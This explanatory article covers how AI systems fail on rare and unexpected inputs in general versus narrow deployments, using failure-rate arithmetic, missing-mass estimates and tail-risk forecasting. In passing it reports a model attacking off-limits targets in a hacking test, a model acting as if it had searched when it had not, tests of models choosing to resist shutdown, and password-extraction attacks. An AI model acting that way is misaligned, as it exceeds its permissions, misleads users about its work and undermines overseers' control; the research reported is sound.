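# Robustness of AI systems to rare and unexpected inputs in general and narrowly scoped deployments

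## What the long tail is, and what makes a deployment general or narrow

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems tend to do worse on inputs that are rare or that their developers did not expect. A system is robust to the extent that it keeps working on such inputs. This has become a practical concern because companies, hospitals and governments now build products on large language models, which learn patterns from very large collections of text and respond to requests in ordinary language. An open-ended deployment of these models, such as Anthropic's chatbot Claude, tries to answer requests on any subject. A scoped deployment, such as an airline's reservation assistant, limits inputs, tasks or actions to a defined domain.

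In most large collections of requests, a few kinds are very common and many others are rare. The long tail is the set of rare kinds, which together make up a substantial share of what a system receives. For example, *Tail-aware N-version Machine Learning Models for Reliable API Recommendation* (2026) is about tools that suggest which ready-made functions a programmer should call. A small number of functions, such as the one that adds an item to a list, account for half of all calls, and a large number of specialised functions account for the other half. Suggestions for the specialised functions tend to be less accurate because the training data contain few examples of each. A tool that handled only the popular functions would seem to work well but would not help with half of the calls.

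Researchers have not settled on one definition of the long tail. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, reviewed the literature and found that some researchers count how often a fact occurs in the training text, while others ask which people and places the text leaves out. A topic that is rare in the training text can also be common in use. For example, one town's rules for collecting rubbish hardly appear on the web, yet they may be the most common topic of questions to the town's own assistant.

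Outputs have a tail as well. A language model samples each next word from a set of probabilities, so the same everyday request can produce a good answer thousands of times and a very strange one once. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a small model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. Restricting a product's inputs does not by itself remove such failures, since an ordinary request can trigger them.

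### Three kinds of rare input

A hospital's diagnostic assistant may be given a case of a disease that most doctors never see. The case is rare but within the system's domain, and the system should diagnose it correctly or indicate that it cannot. Badhe and colleagues cite a test in which open-source models missed about 60% of the rare diseases, even though the prompt listed the patient's relevant signs. They describe a similar weakness in law, where models that do well on bar exam questions often give fabricated answers about local statutes.

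A customer who asks a bank's assistant for a poem creates a different problem. The model can easily write one, but the bank never set out to offer poems, so the assistant should decline or point the customer elsewhere. The request is an out-of-scope input, one the product should not handle whether or not the model could answer it. Some out-of-scope requests carry more risk. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, give the example of a customer asking a shop's orders and returns assistant for medical advice.

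Other inputs combine common elements in a rare way. Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant to block a lost card, a routine request, but writes half of the message in Hindi and half in English. Declining would be a false refusal, the rejection of a request that the product should have handled. Badhe and colleagues attribute models' trouble with mixed languages to the rarity of the mixture, since the models can handle each language separately. They report a similar drop in performance when people write Indian languages in Latin letters, even where the model appears to have inferred correctly what the person wanted. An unusual setting can have the same effect as unusual wording. For example, an instruction to cancel everything after Friday is routine in a calendar but dangerous in a hospital's medication system.

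### What "narrow" can describe

People call a system narrow for at least four reasons and often do not say which they mean. The model may have been trained on data for a single task. The product may accept only certain inputs, or it may allow only certain outputs and actions. The operator may admit only certain users, such as trained radiologists, whose questions are likely to be more predictable than the public's.

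Official and academic definitions use different items from this list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the range of tasks, defining general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks rather than serve one specific function or domain. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) also considers tools. It studies agents, which are language models that take actions through other software, and its example of a domain-specific agent can look up airline tickets and issue refunds but cannot browse the internet or run arbitrary code. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts self-driving cars as narrow systems. Their task is narrow, but their cameras take in whatever happens on the street.

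GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for questions about public services, is narrow in some of these ways and not in others. Its model is general. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) says the tool runs on the same language model as Claude, and *GOV.UK Chat*, a technical record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, says the government does not train the model further. The restrictions are all outside the model. The software rejects any question in which it detects an email address, a phone number or a card number, and sorts the rest into categories that determine the type of response. Answers draw on roughly 100,000 pages of government guidance, and another automated check can block an answer before the user sees it. The tool makes no decisions and takes no actions on anyone's behalf. The technical record describes a four-week test with up to 2,000 people, who could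 reach the tool only through the government's app.

So the breadth of the model and the breadth of the product can vary separately:

| | Open product | Scoped product |
|---|---|---|
| **General model** | Claude, which takes questions on any subject | GOV.UK Chat, which uses the same model and answers only from government guidance |
| **Specialised model** | A car that drives itself on any road in any conditions | A camera-based system that helps to land aircraft under stated conditions |

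The car belongs under "open" even though its task is narrow, because its designers have placed no limit on the situations it may face. Engineers call the stated conditions under which a system should work its operational design domain. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, note that for a car at level 5, the highest level of automation, this domain is the whole real world. Such a car has specialised training but faces as many unexpected situations as any chatbot, probably with less time to respond.

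### Out of scope and out of distribution

An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data on which developers trained or tested the system. Whether an input is "out of scope" depends on a decision about what the product is for. Authors often conflate the two. Li and colleagues apply "out-of-distribution" to any request beyond a service's supported tasks. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) uses OOD, the usual abbreviation for out-of-distribution, to mean "out-of-domain".

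The bank's poem is out of scope but in distribution relative to the model's training data, which included many poems. A rare traffic sign can be the opposite. Hodge and colleagues describe a sign detector for a car on the European market, where one sign appears in only a few training images. That sign is in scope because the car has to obey it, but the model may not have learned it. A Chinese sign would be out of scope for the same car.

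The difference matters when building a filter, because one that looks for strangeness will let the poem through and may stop the rare but legitimate case. Li and colleagues tested both difficulties. They took a public collection of banking questions covering 77 kinds of request and treated 38 kinds as supported and 39 as unsupported, so a normal banking question could still fall outside the service. They also had a language model reword 500 supported questions without changing the customer's purpose.

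Neither label determines whether the model's answer will be correct. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) separately defines a model's scope as the set of inputs x for which the model's answer f(x) equals the true answer Ω(x), and calls every other input "out of model scope". The name is unfortunate because this scope has nothing to do with what a product permits. A strange input can fall inside the set and an ordinary one outside it, and the boundary will probably move if engineers swap in another model. The definition is exact, but nobody can apply it directly to a running system because they would already need to know the true answer.

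*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses nearly the same phrase for whether the internal state of an aircraft's network contains the features its estimate depends on, which engineers can check during operation. It addresses the danger that an image looks valid and yields a confident estimate even though those features are missing.

### Distribution shift and the meaning of a failure rate

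Distribution shift is a change between the inputs on which developers built or tested a system and the inputs it receives in use. One common form is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs x changes while the correct answer y to each input stays the same, so p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. Other causes they list include blurred cameras, heavier rain than the designers allowed for, and training data that lack dangerous situations. Correct answers can change too. When a parliament raises a tax threshold, the same question about it has a new answer. Shift can also make inputs from the long tail common, as when a company launches its product in a new country and a language that was rare among its users becomes the usual one.

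A failure rate means little unless the population of inputs is specified. The overall rate is an average of the failure rates for each kind of input, weighted by that kind's share of traffic. Suppose an assistant fails on 1% of common requests and 30% of rare ones. Its overall failure rate is 2.45% if rare requests make up 5% of traffic, and 9.7% if they make up 30%.

Published figures can mislead readers who overlook which cases were tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked off-limits targets in 55.4% of cases in a hacking exercise. OpenAI had selected the hardest tasks, planted the targets as a temptation and switched off the usual safeguards, so the figure is not an estimate of how often customers would see such conduct. The company warns that error rates from its tests on difficult user conversations are "not representative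 of average production traffic".

Representative inputs predict a model's behaviour in use better than deliberately difficult ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. From these replies they forecast whether particular kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common after release. Across all the kinds tracked, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time when the true rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. For disallowed content, such as sexual material, they could compare the method with forecasts from deliberately difficult prompts. The simulation was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%, little better than chance. The researchers left out business accounts,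 traffic from outside developers and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only part of the models' use. Ordinary traffic also contains few examples of any one rare event, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) concludes that evaluations of this type lack resolution in the tail.

### Three positions on breadth

There is no agreement on which combination of model and product handles rare inputs best. One view is that narrow products are safer because they receive fewer unexpected inputs. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues for models limited to a single domain, such as structural analysis, and calls their inability to handle anything else a "deliberate and desirable limitation". The paper predicts that such models will give fewer confident wrong answers on unfamiliar problems. That depends on the models failing visibly, and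 the aircraft landing research was motivated by the concern that a specialised network may not fail visibly.

Others hold that general models are more robust because their training covered more. Badhe and colleagues cite evidence that larger models lose less of the tail, although they also report that the gains from scale have been mainly on common facts. When Hong and colleagues replaced OpenAI's GPT-4o with the stronger GPT-5 in a test of agents that follow company policies, the share of runs that broke a security or safety requirement fell from 52% to 20%, which is probably still too high for a bank. Neither result isolates the effect of breadth, because a larger or newer model also differs in many other ways.

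The remaining position is that the best arrangement is a general model inside a narrow product, such as GOV.UK Chat. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy has risen from 76% to 90%, and that the tool scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government. These results come from the government team's assessment of its own product, on the subject the product was built for. Hong and colleagues give a more general reason to expect an advantage: when tasks and tools are bounded, designers can list what the agent must never do and enforce much of the list with ordinary software checks. Those checks cover only the dangers the designers foresaw, so the product still depends on the model for everything else.

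## How rare inputs add up to failures, and why testing misses them

A product's overall failure rate, F, is the traffic-weighted average from the previous section. Written as a sum, with p for each input type's share of requests and e for the system's error rate on that type, it is:

F = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₖeₖ

Reliability engineers call the set of shares an operational profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a language model's reliability relative to such a profile and a stated definition of failure. A model's reliability within a single domain can therefore differ from its reliability across everything people might ask of it.

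Suppose that 99% of requests are common and the system fails on 0.1% of them. The other 1% are rare, and it fails on 20% of those. Over 10 million requests the failures are:

| | Share of requests | Error rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common requests | 99% | 0.1% | 9,900 |
| Rare requests | 1% | 20% | 20,000 |
| All requests | 100% | 0.299% | 29,900 |

The rare requests cause two thirds of the failures. Halving the error rate on them would prevent 10,000 failures, while halving it on common requests would prevent 4,950. The overall accuracy of 99.7% doesn't show this, and many teams would probably consider the work finished at that benchmark score. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) explains why further gains matter. Over a million queries, a model with 99.9% accuracy makes 1,000 errors and one with 99.999% accuracy makes 10.

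A test set of 1,000 requests drawn at random from the same traffic would contain about ten rare ones, and the system would fail on about two of them. Ten cases are too few to estimate an error rate. Rare requests also usually come in many types. If there are 100 equally common types, each makes up one request in 10,000, and any given type has only about a 10% chance of appearing in the test. Over 10 million requests, the same type would appear about 1,000 times. Dorman and colleagues make a similar point about strange outputs, and expect events that nobody observed during development to become prominent once a model is widely used.

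### How many clean tests are enough

Testing often finds no failures. If the true failure rate is F, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − F)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when F is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after n tests without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million, or about 4.7 million if one test fails.

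Drug safety researchers use the rule of three when a trial records no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that detecting no events does not show a treatment is harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for harm. The same question applies to the automated graders that check most AI outputs. If a grader misses half of all failures, finding none in n outputs supports an upper limit of 6/n on the failure rate, rather than 3/n.

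The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes, but the limits it gives for them are much weaker. If rare requests are 1% of traffic, 10,000 tests without a failure put the overall failure rate below 0.03%. Only about 100 of those tests involved rare requests, so the limit for rare requests is 3%.

All of this assumes that the tests are independent and come from the same mix of requests as the product's real traffic. Ten thousand rewordings of one question aren't independent, so they should be counted as closer to one test than to 10,000.

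In practice, a behaviour must be more common than the rule of three suggests for testing to detect it reliably. Williams and colleagues, who forecast misbehaviour by replaying real ChatGPT conversations, sampled about 700,000 responses to look for uncatalogued kinds of misbehaviour. The rule of three would give a limit of about 0.0004%, but they used a threshold of 0.003%, roughly seven times higher. They did so because they assumed that an audit would reliably detect a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new behaviours at once. They add that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would be unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million.

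The researchers' largest error was in forecasting how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of the gap to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which a larger sample would not have removed.

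Testers need fewer runs if they concentrate on inputs that are likely to fail and then correct the estimate for the oversampling, a technique called importance sampling. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* applies it to school math problems whose details can be varied, where a small set of inputs failed at disproportionately high rates. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* breaks one small probability into a product of larger ones. To estimate a one-in-a-thousand event, for example, a tester can find the worst tenth of cases, generate more cases like them, take the worst tenth of those, and repeat once more. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long responses.

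Those estimates depend on the prompts, which the researchers drew from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary. The probabilities changed substantially when they changed the distribution, and they say the results are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Estimating that rate requires knowing what users send, even with an efficient search method.

### Estimating what the sample left out

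A log of past requests can be used to estimate the probability that the next request will be of a type not in the log, which is called the missing mass. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of types that appear exactly once in the log, divided by the total number of requests in it. The statistician I. J. Good published this method in 1953, and it grew out of work with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025).

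Suppose a bank sorts 100,000 logged requests into types and finds that 4,000 types appear only once. It can estimate that 4% of future requests will be of types missing from the log. Yi (2026), in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, presents such estimates as the result of holding out one observation at a time. If the bank removes a request from the log and compares it with the rest, the request will look new only if no other shares its type. This is true of 4,000 of the 100,000 requests, so about 4% of future requests should be of new types.

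*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a bound on the estimate's error. With 95% confidence, an estimate from 100,000 independent observations is within about 1.6 percentage points of the truth. With 1,000 observations, the margin is about 16 points, which is too wide to be very useful, though the bound is for the worst case and typical errors are smaller. Real requests are also not fully independent, since thousands of people may ask an assistant the same question after a news story.

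The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a type. If the bank files every message about a lost card under one heading, almost nothing looks new, but if it separates them by language, card and country, many combinations will appear only once. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this with data from motion sensors worn by two people. Sorting the recordings by activity gave 14 types, adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement as well gave 78. With each refinement, a larger share of the data fell into types with few examples. Merging types always has the opposite effect, so a coarse list makes coverage look better than it is.

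Pal and colleagues measure the share of use that falls into types with fewer than some minimum number of examples, which is a broader measure than missing mass. With a minimum of five and very fine types, they put this share at about 95% for the sensor data. They found the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and argue that the match shows a general pattern. This evidence is weak, because 275 admissions spread over many codes will leave most codes with few examples in any hospital. They also calculated these shares from the observed frequencies, not with the Good–Turing formula.

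One way to avoid drawing hard boundaries between types of request is to ask whether a new request is similar to an old one. Yi proves that, for values already seen a given number of times, the estimate can use overlapping neighbourhoods of similar values without increasing the order of the worst-case error. But the rule for similarity has to be fixed in advance, so someone still has to make the judgment about types, at an earlier stage.

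Missing mass measures how often requests are of unseen types, not how often the system fails on them. If 4% of requests are of unseen types and the system fails on a fifth of those, they add 0.8 percentage points to the failure rate. If it handles unseen types as well as familiar ones, they add almost nothing. The missing-mass estimate gives p, the probability in the failure sum, for everything outside the sample, but e, the failure rate on those inputs, has to be estimated separately.

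### Forecasting the worst cases from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that a test has not yet produced. They start from the observation that a pass or fail result discards information. Because the model samples its words, the same query may get a safe answer on one attempt and a harmful one on the next. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a sampled response to it shows the behaviour in question. Two queries that both passed can have elicitation probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a billion, so the first was far more likely to fail.

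From these probabilities the researchers define several measures of risk for a deployment of n queries. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad response when the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Here pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i. The aggregate risk can be high even if every query is fairly safe. With 10,000 queries that each have a one-in-10,000 chance of a bad response, the chance of at least one bad response is about 63%. The paper also forecasts behaviour frequency, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

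All three depend on the highest elicitation probabilities, most of which a small test set will not contain. The researchers extrapolate to them with what they call the Gumbel-tail method:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test queries. For a specific response, the model's own word probabilities give p directly. Otherwise the tester samples many responses and counts.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities and rises as p rises.
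3. Take the ten highest scores and, for each, estimate the share S of queries that would score higher.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, log S = aψ + b.
5. For a deployment of n queries, set S to 1/n and solve for the score: ψ = −(log n + b)/a.
6. Convert the score back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose that one test query in 100 scores above −2.0 and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5. If this trend is linear, each tenfold increase in queries raises the top score by 0.5, so the top score among 100,000 queries should be about −0.5. Converted to probabilities, these scores mean that the worst query in a test of 1,000 produces the behaviour about 1% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 is forecast to produce it about 19% of the time.

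The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. The largest values of many kinds of random quantity follow one of three patterns. In one of these, the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of S falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues chose that pattern partly by analogy with how language models improve during training. Their argument is an intuition, not a proof, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

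The main experiments used requests for dangerous information that a model ought to refuse. A language model wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics. For four Anthropic models, the researchers made forecasts from test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

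The average error is less reassuring, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since most forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have missed by a factor of more than a thousand. The probabilities were mostly tiny, so even these misses were small in absolute terms, but the relative error matters to a developer who wants to know whether a failure will occur once or a thousand times. Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 queries did somewhat better, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method.

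Another experiment is closer to ordinary products, where developers usually adapt a general model to a task by giving it standing instructions, called a system prompt. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales, medicine and education. They then used multiple-choice questions to measure how likely each prompt was to make the model choose a misaligned option, such as resisting a shutdown. On a scale from 0 to 1, the forecasts for the worst system prompt were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The researchers acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open conversation.

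Later work has tried to improve the measurements used in the forecast. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers a sampling method that could estimate elicitation probabilities more precisely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 309 harmful queries with 25 paraphrases each. It estimated the risk for 30% of the resulting prompts, then used those estimates to approximate the chance that the worst remaining prompt would exceed a given risk level. The approximation was reliable, but the random split probably put paraphrases of the same query in both groups, which makes the task easier.

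### Whether the test resembles the deployment

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and differ only in number. They suggest drawing test queries from past usage or a small trial release. They also note that attackers may adapt and that users may use a model in new settings.

The assumption that test inputs match real traffic is easier to defend for a scoped product. Customers use an airline's reservation assistant for a limited set of purposes, so last month's log is probably a fair guide to next month's requests. The operator can list the permitted inputs, check that the test covers them and notice when traffic changes. An open-ended assistant has no such list, and its users find new uses as the model improves. Williams and colleagues attribute changes in its traffic to new applications, world events and new connected tools, among other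 things. They also found that forecasts were less accurate when the data matched current traffic poorly. Forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, compared with 2.44 for forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of older conversations. A scoped product's traffic can also stop matching the test, for example when the law changes or an attacker targets the product.

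*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that even when test and deployment inputs share a distribution, the forecast is reliable only if the test set happens to include the riskiest kinds of input. If one of these kinds is common enough to appear in deployment but too rare to appear in the test, the fitted line does not account for it. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimised to extract it. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained no such attack, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one.

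Schwarzer and Niekum found the same problem with prompts from real users. They took WildChat prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, even though they had randomly split the prompts between test and deployment. This suggests that the low rate of underestimates in the earlier study may not hold more generally. In that study, one model generated all the queries on each topic from a single set of instructions, so the small and large sets probably contained similar kinds of queries.

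Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly split a large collection of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, and adjusted the model to reduce the gap between forecast and result. In the password experiment, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. An early version of the training, without safeguards, improved the forecast by making the model more dangerous, raising the highest chance of a leak from about 11% to over 50%. The main version therefore blocks adjustments that would raise a risk score. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. The training also requires risk scores for a deployment-sized set of inputs.

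A Good–Turing estimate could serve as a rough warning. If many types in the test set appear only once, deployment will contain kinds of input that the line doesn't account for. A low estimate gives only limited reassurance, because an attack that makes up one request in a million barely affects the missing mass but can still determine the worst-query risk.

### What a narrower scope changes

Restricting a product to a narrower task removes some types of request from the failure sum. If a bank's assistant reliably turns away medical questions, wrong medical answers no longer count towards its total. In the worked example, rare requests are the larger source of failures, and a filter that caught some of them would reduce that source. Error rates on the remaining types stay the same unless engineers use the narrower task to improve them. For example, a customer who reports a lost card in a mixture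 of Hindi and English is making a rare request that is still in scope, and is still likely to get a worse answer.

By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below one in a million takes 3 million clean tests, whether the product answers questions on everything or only on baggage allowances. But a narrow scope lets the operator run more of its tests on each type of input. Thirty thousand clean tests spread evenly over 3,000 types give ten per type, which can't rule out an error rate of up to about 26% on any one of them. Spread over 30 types, the same tests give a thousand per type and lower that limit to 0.3%.

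Missing mass usually falls as well, because a log of the same size contains fewer new types when the product permits fewer subjects. How far it falls again depends on how a type is defined. An assistant for welfare benefits covers one subject, but its users can have many thousands of combinations of age, income, housing, disability and immigration status, and a rule may treat each differently.

Narrowing a product's scope doesn't reduce the number of requests it receives. The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of requests, so a scoped product with a tenth of the failure rate in the worked example and ten times the traffic would produce the same 29,900 failures. Even at a failure rate of one in a million, 10 million requests would produce about ten failures, and almost certainly at least one. Similarly, when an agent must succeed at every attempt within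 a task, its chance of failing the task rises with the number of attempts.

Many narrowly scoped products get too little traffic to show how often they fail on rare inputs. A service that receives 50,000 requests a year would need 60 years of logs without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below one in a million. At that rate, it would average only one failure every 20 years.

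## What open-ended products receive from their users

The companies that run open-ended assistants hold the largest samples of what people send to them. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on the consumer versions of ChatGPT and used a language model to sort the messages into 24 categories. By July 2025, three broad topics made up about 77% of messages: practical guidance (29%), writing (24%) and seeking information (24%). Over the whole period studied, computer programming accounted for 4.2% of messages and data analysis for 0.4%.

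ChatGPT users were sending about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, so even the smallest of these categories, at 0.4%, received about 72 million a week. Most of the long tail of rare requests is inside the categories, and 24 categories are too few to show it. For example, a request for data analysis could concern a shop's sales or the results of a drug trial.

The mix also changes quickly. Between July 2024 and July 2025, writing fell from 36% of messages to 24%, while seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. Messages involving images and other media rose from 2% to just over 7%, with a spike after OpenAI released a new image generator. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the share of these media messages at 7.8% worldwide and above 10% in Brazil and Colombia. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people had tried twice as many kinds of task six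 months after signing up as in their first month. More than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English. The share of users has grown fastest for Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese, which all have far less text on the web than English or Spanish.

The company samples omit some users and conversations. Chatterji and colleagues excluded business accounts, people under 18, users who had opted out of sharing data for training, deleted conversations and banned accounts, and some of the strangest traffic probably comes from these groups. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only individual accounts, and the company warns that it likely underrepresents business and technical use. Results for one assistant may not apply to another. Chatterji and colleagues contrast their 4.2% for programming with an Anthropic study in which programming made up 33% of work-related Claude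 conversations, and they attribute the difference partly to different users. Before sharing grouped usage data with researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, Anthropic removed or redacted groups covering 3% to 4% of conversations. This hardly affects a study of common uses, but it could remove every example of a rare kind of request.

### Public collections

Outside researchers mostly rely on conversations that users agreed to make public. WildChat, the collection used in some of the forecasting experiments above, came from a website that offered free access to ChatGPT's models in exchange for consent to share the logs. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered conversations that users of five assistants had posted through public links. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) recruited 1,058 people and asked each to complete two tasks of their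 own choosing with a chatbot while privately noting what they were thinking.

| Collection | Conversations | Median length | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 3.2 million | One question and one answer | People who accepted publication in return for free access |
| ShareChat | 142,808 | Two exchanges | Conversations that someone thought worth sharing |
| ThoughtTrace | 2,155 | Four exchanges | Recruited participants, mostly young and with degrees |

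These biases are large enough to change conclusions. Among the ChatGPT conversations in ShareChat, 34% of messages sought information and about 10% concerned writing, compared with 24% for each in OpenAI's sample from July 2025. People probably don't publish conversations in which they asked ChatGPT to fix an email, but the two samples also covered different periods and used different classifiers. Yan and colleagues' classifier matched human labels on 82% of 100 test messages, which is adequate for measuring large topics but not one that makes up 0.4% of traffic. Estimates of hostile input also vary between datasets. The same automated filter flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat and 6.05% in WildChat.

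In ThoughtTrace, Jin and colleagues found that nine of 36 subtopics each made up more than 5% of the data, and the rest formed a long tail. They also found that 57% of user messages extended an earlier task, so the input to the model is often a whole conversation. Chatterji and colleagues give the example of "10 more", which can't be understood without the request before it.

A common request can also hide an unusual need. One ThoughtTrace participant asked a routine question about preparing for a trip, but their private notes showed that they were anxious and had little experience abroad. Leading models had difficulty inferring such thoughts from the conversation. Sorting logs by topic would group this message with thousands of other travel questions.

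### Long messages and pasted text

User messages in ShareChat average 135 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or roughly 100 English words. The standard deviation is 1,821 tokens because a few messages are extremely long. User messages in WildChat average almost 2,000 tokens, also with a very wide spread.

Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, extracted 2.3 million distinct English prompts from WildChat. The longest had about 700,000 characters, the length of a long novel. The researchers read the 200 longest and found mainly pasted code and documents and jailbreak attempts, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. They then removed about 600,000 prompts, a quarter of the total, that were longer than 7,000 characters or began with known jailbreak phrases. Very long or adversarial inputs were therefore not especially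 rare in this collection.

Users mostly paste text for ordinary tasks. Chatterji and colleagues found that in about two thirds of writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate, summarise or otherwise work on text they supplied. Writing makes up a quarter of messages, so perhaps one message in six is a request of this kind. Even when the instruction is as common as "shorten this", the text can be a tenancy agreement, a suicide note or a page containing hidden commands.

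Kim and colleagues' classifier found 14,727 questions about digital security and privacy among the remaining 1.7 million prompts, or 0.9%. Such questions were so rare that the researchers had to search by keyword to collect enough examples to check the classifier. Some kinds of request were also less common than others within the topic. In a sample of 450 prompts spread evenly over nine subtopics, a third asked for general knowledge, 10% asked about the model's own security and 7% sought help with attacks or other harmful acts.

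### Small shares of a billion users

Some rare conversations are among the most dangerous to mishandle. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the first two into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time, and the same calculation gives the third.

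| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. The message figure for suicide also uses a broader definition, which includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

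OpenAI has not revised these shares in its later updates, but its user base has grown. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February, and by August the company reported more than a billion users. If 0.15% of users still show signs of suicidal planning, that is now about 1.5 million people.

OpenAI produced the estimates by writing detailed guides to the signs of each problem, consulting clinicians, and using an automated system to flag conversations in live traffic. It calls the results an initial analysis and warns that they may change materially. When a condition is rare, false positives can outnumber true cases. Suppose 1,000 users in a million show signs of crisis. A detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else will flag 900 true cases and 999 false ones, so the apparent share will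 be 0.19% instead of 0.1%. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases, but it does not explain how far it corrected the published shares for them.

Usage figures also depend on how a study defines each kind of use. Anthropic sampled about 4.5 million Claude conversations from April 2025 to study emotional use. After a pilot, it excluded requests to create content, which had made up a large part of the first sample. Otherwise, a classifier might count a novelist's request for a sad scene as a person seeking comfort.

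OpenAI's figures give a rough p for these conversations in the failure sum, but no e. The company estimated that a model update had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%, but it didn't publish the rate before or after. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new model met the company's standard 91% of the time, up from 77%, but these tests don't measure the failure rate in ordinary use. If only 1% of the 1.2 million people received a bad response, that would be 12,000 people a week.

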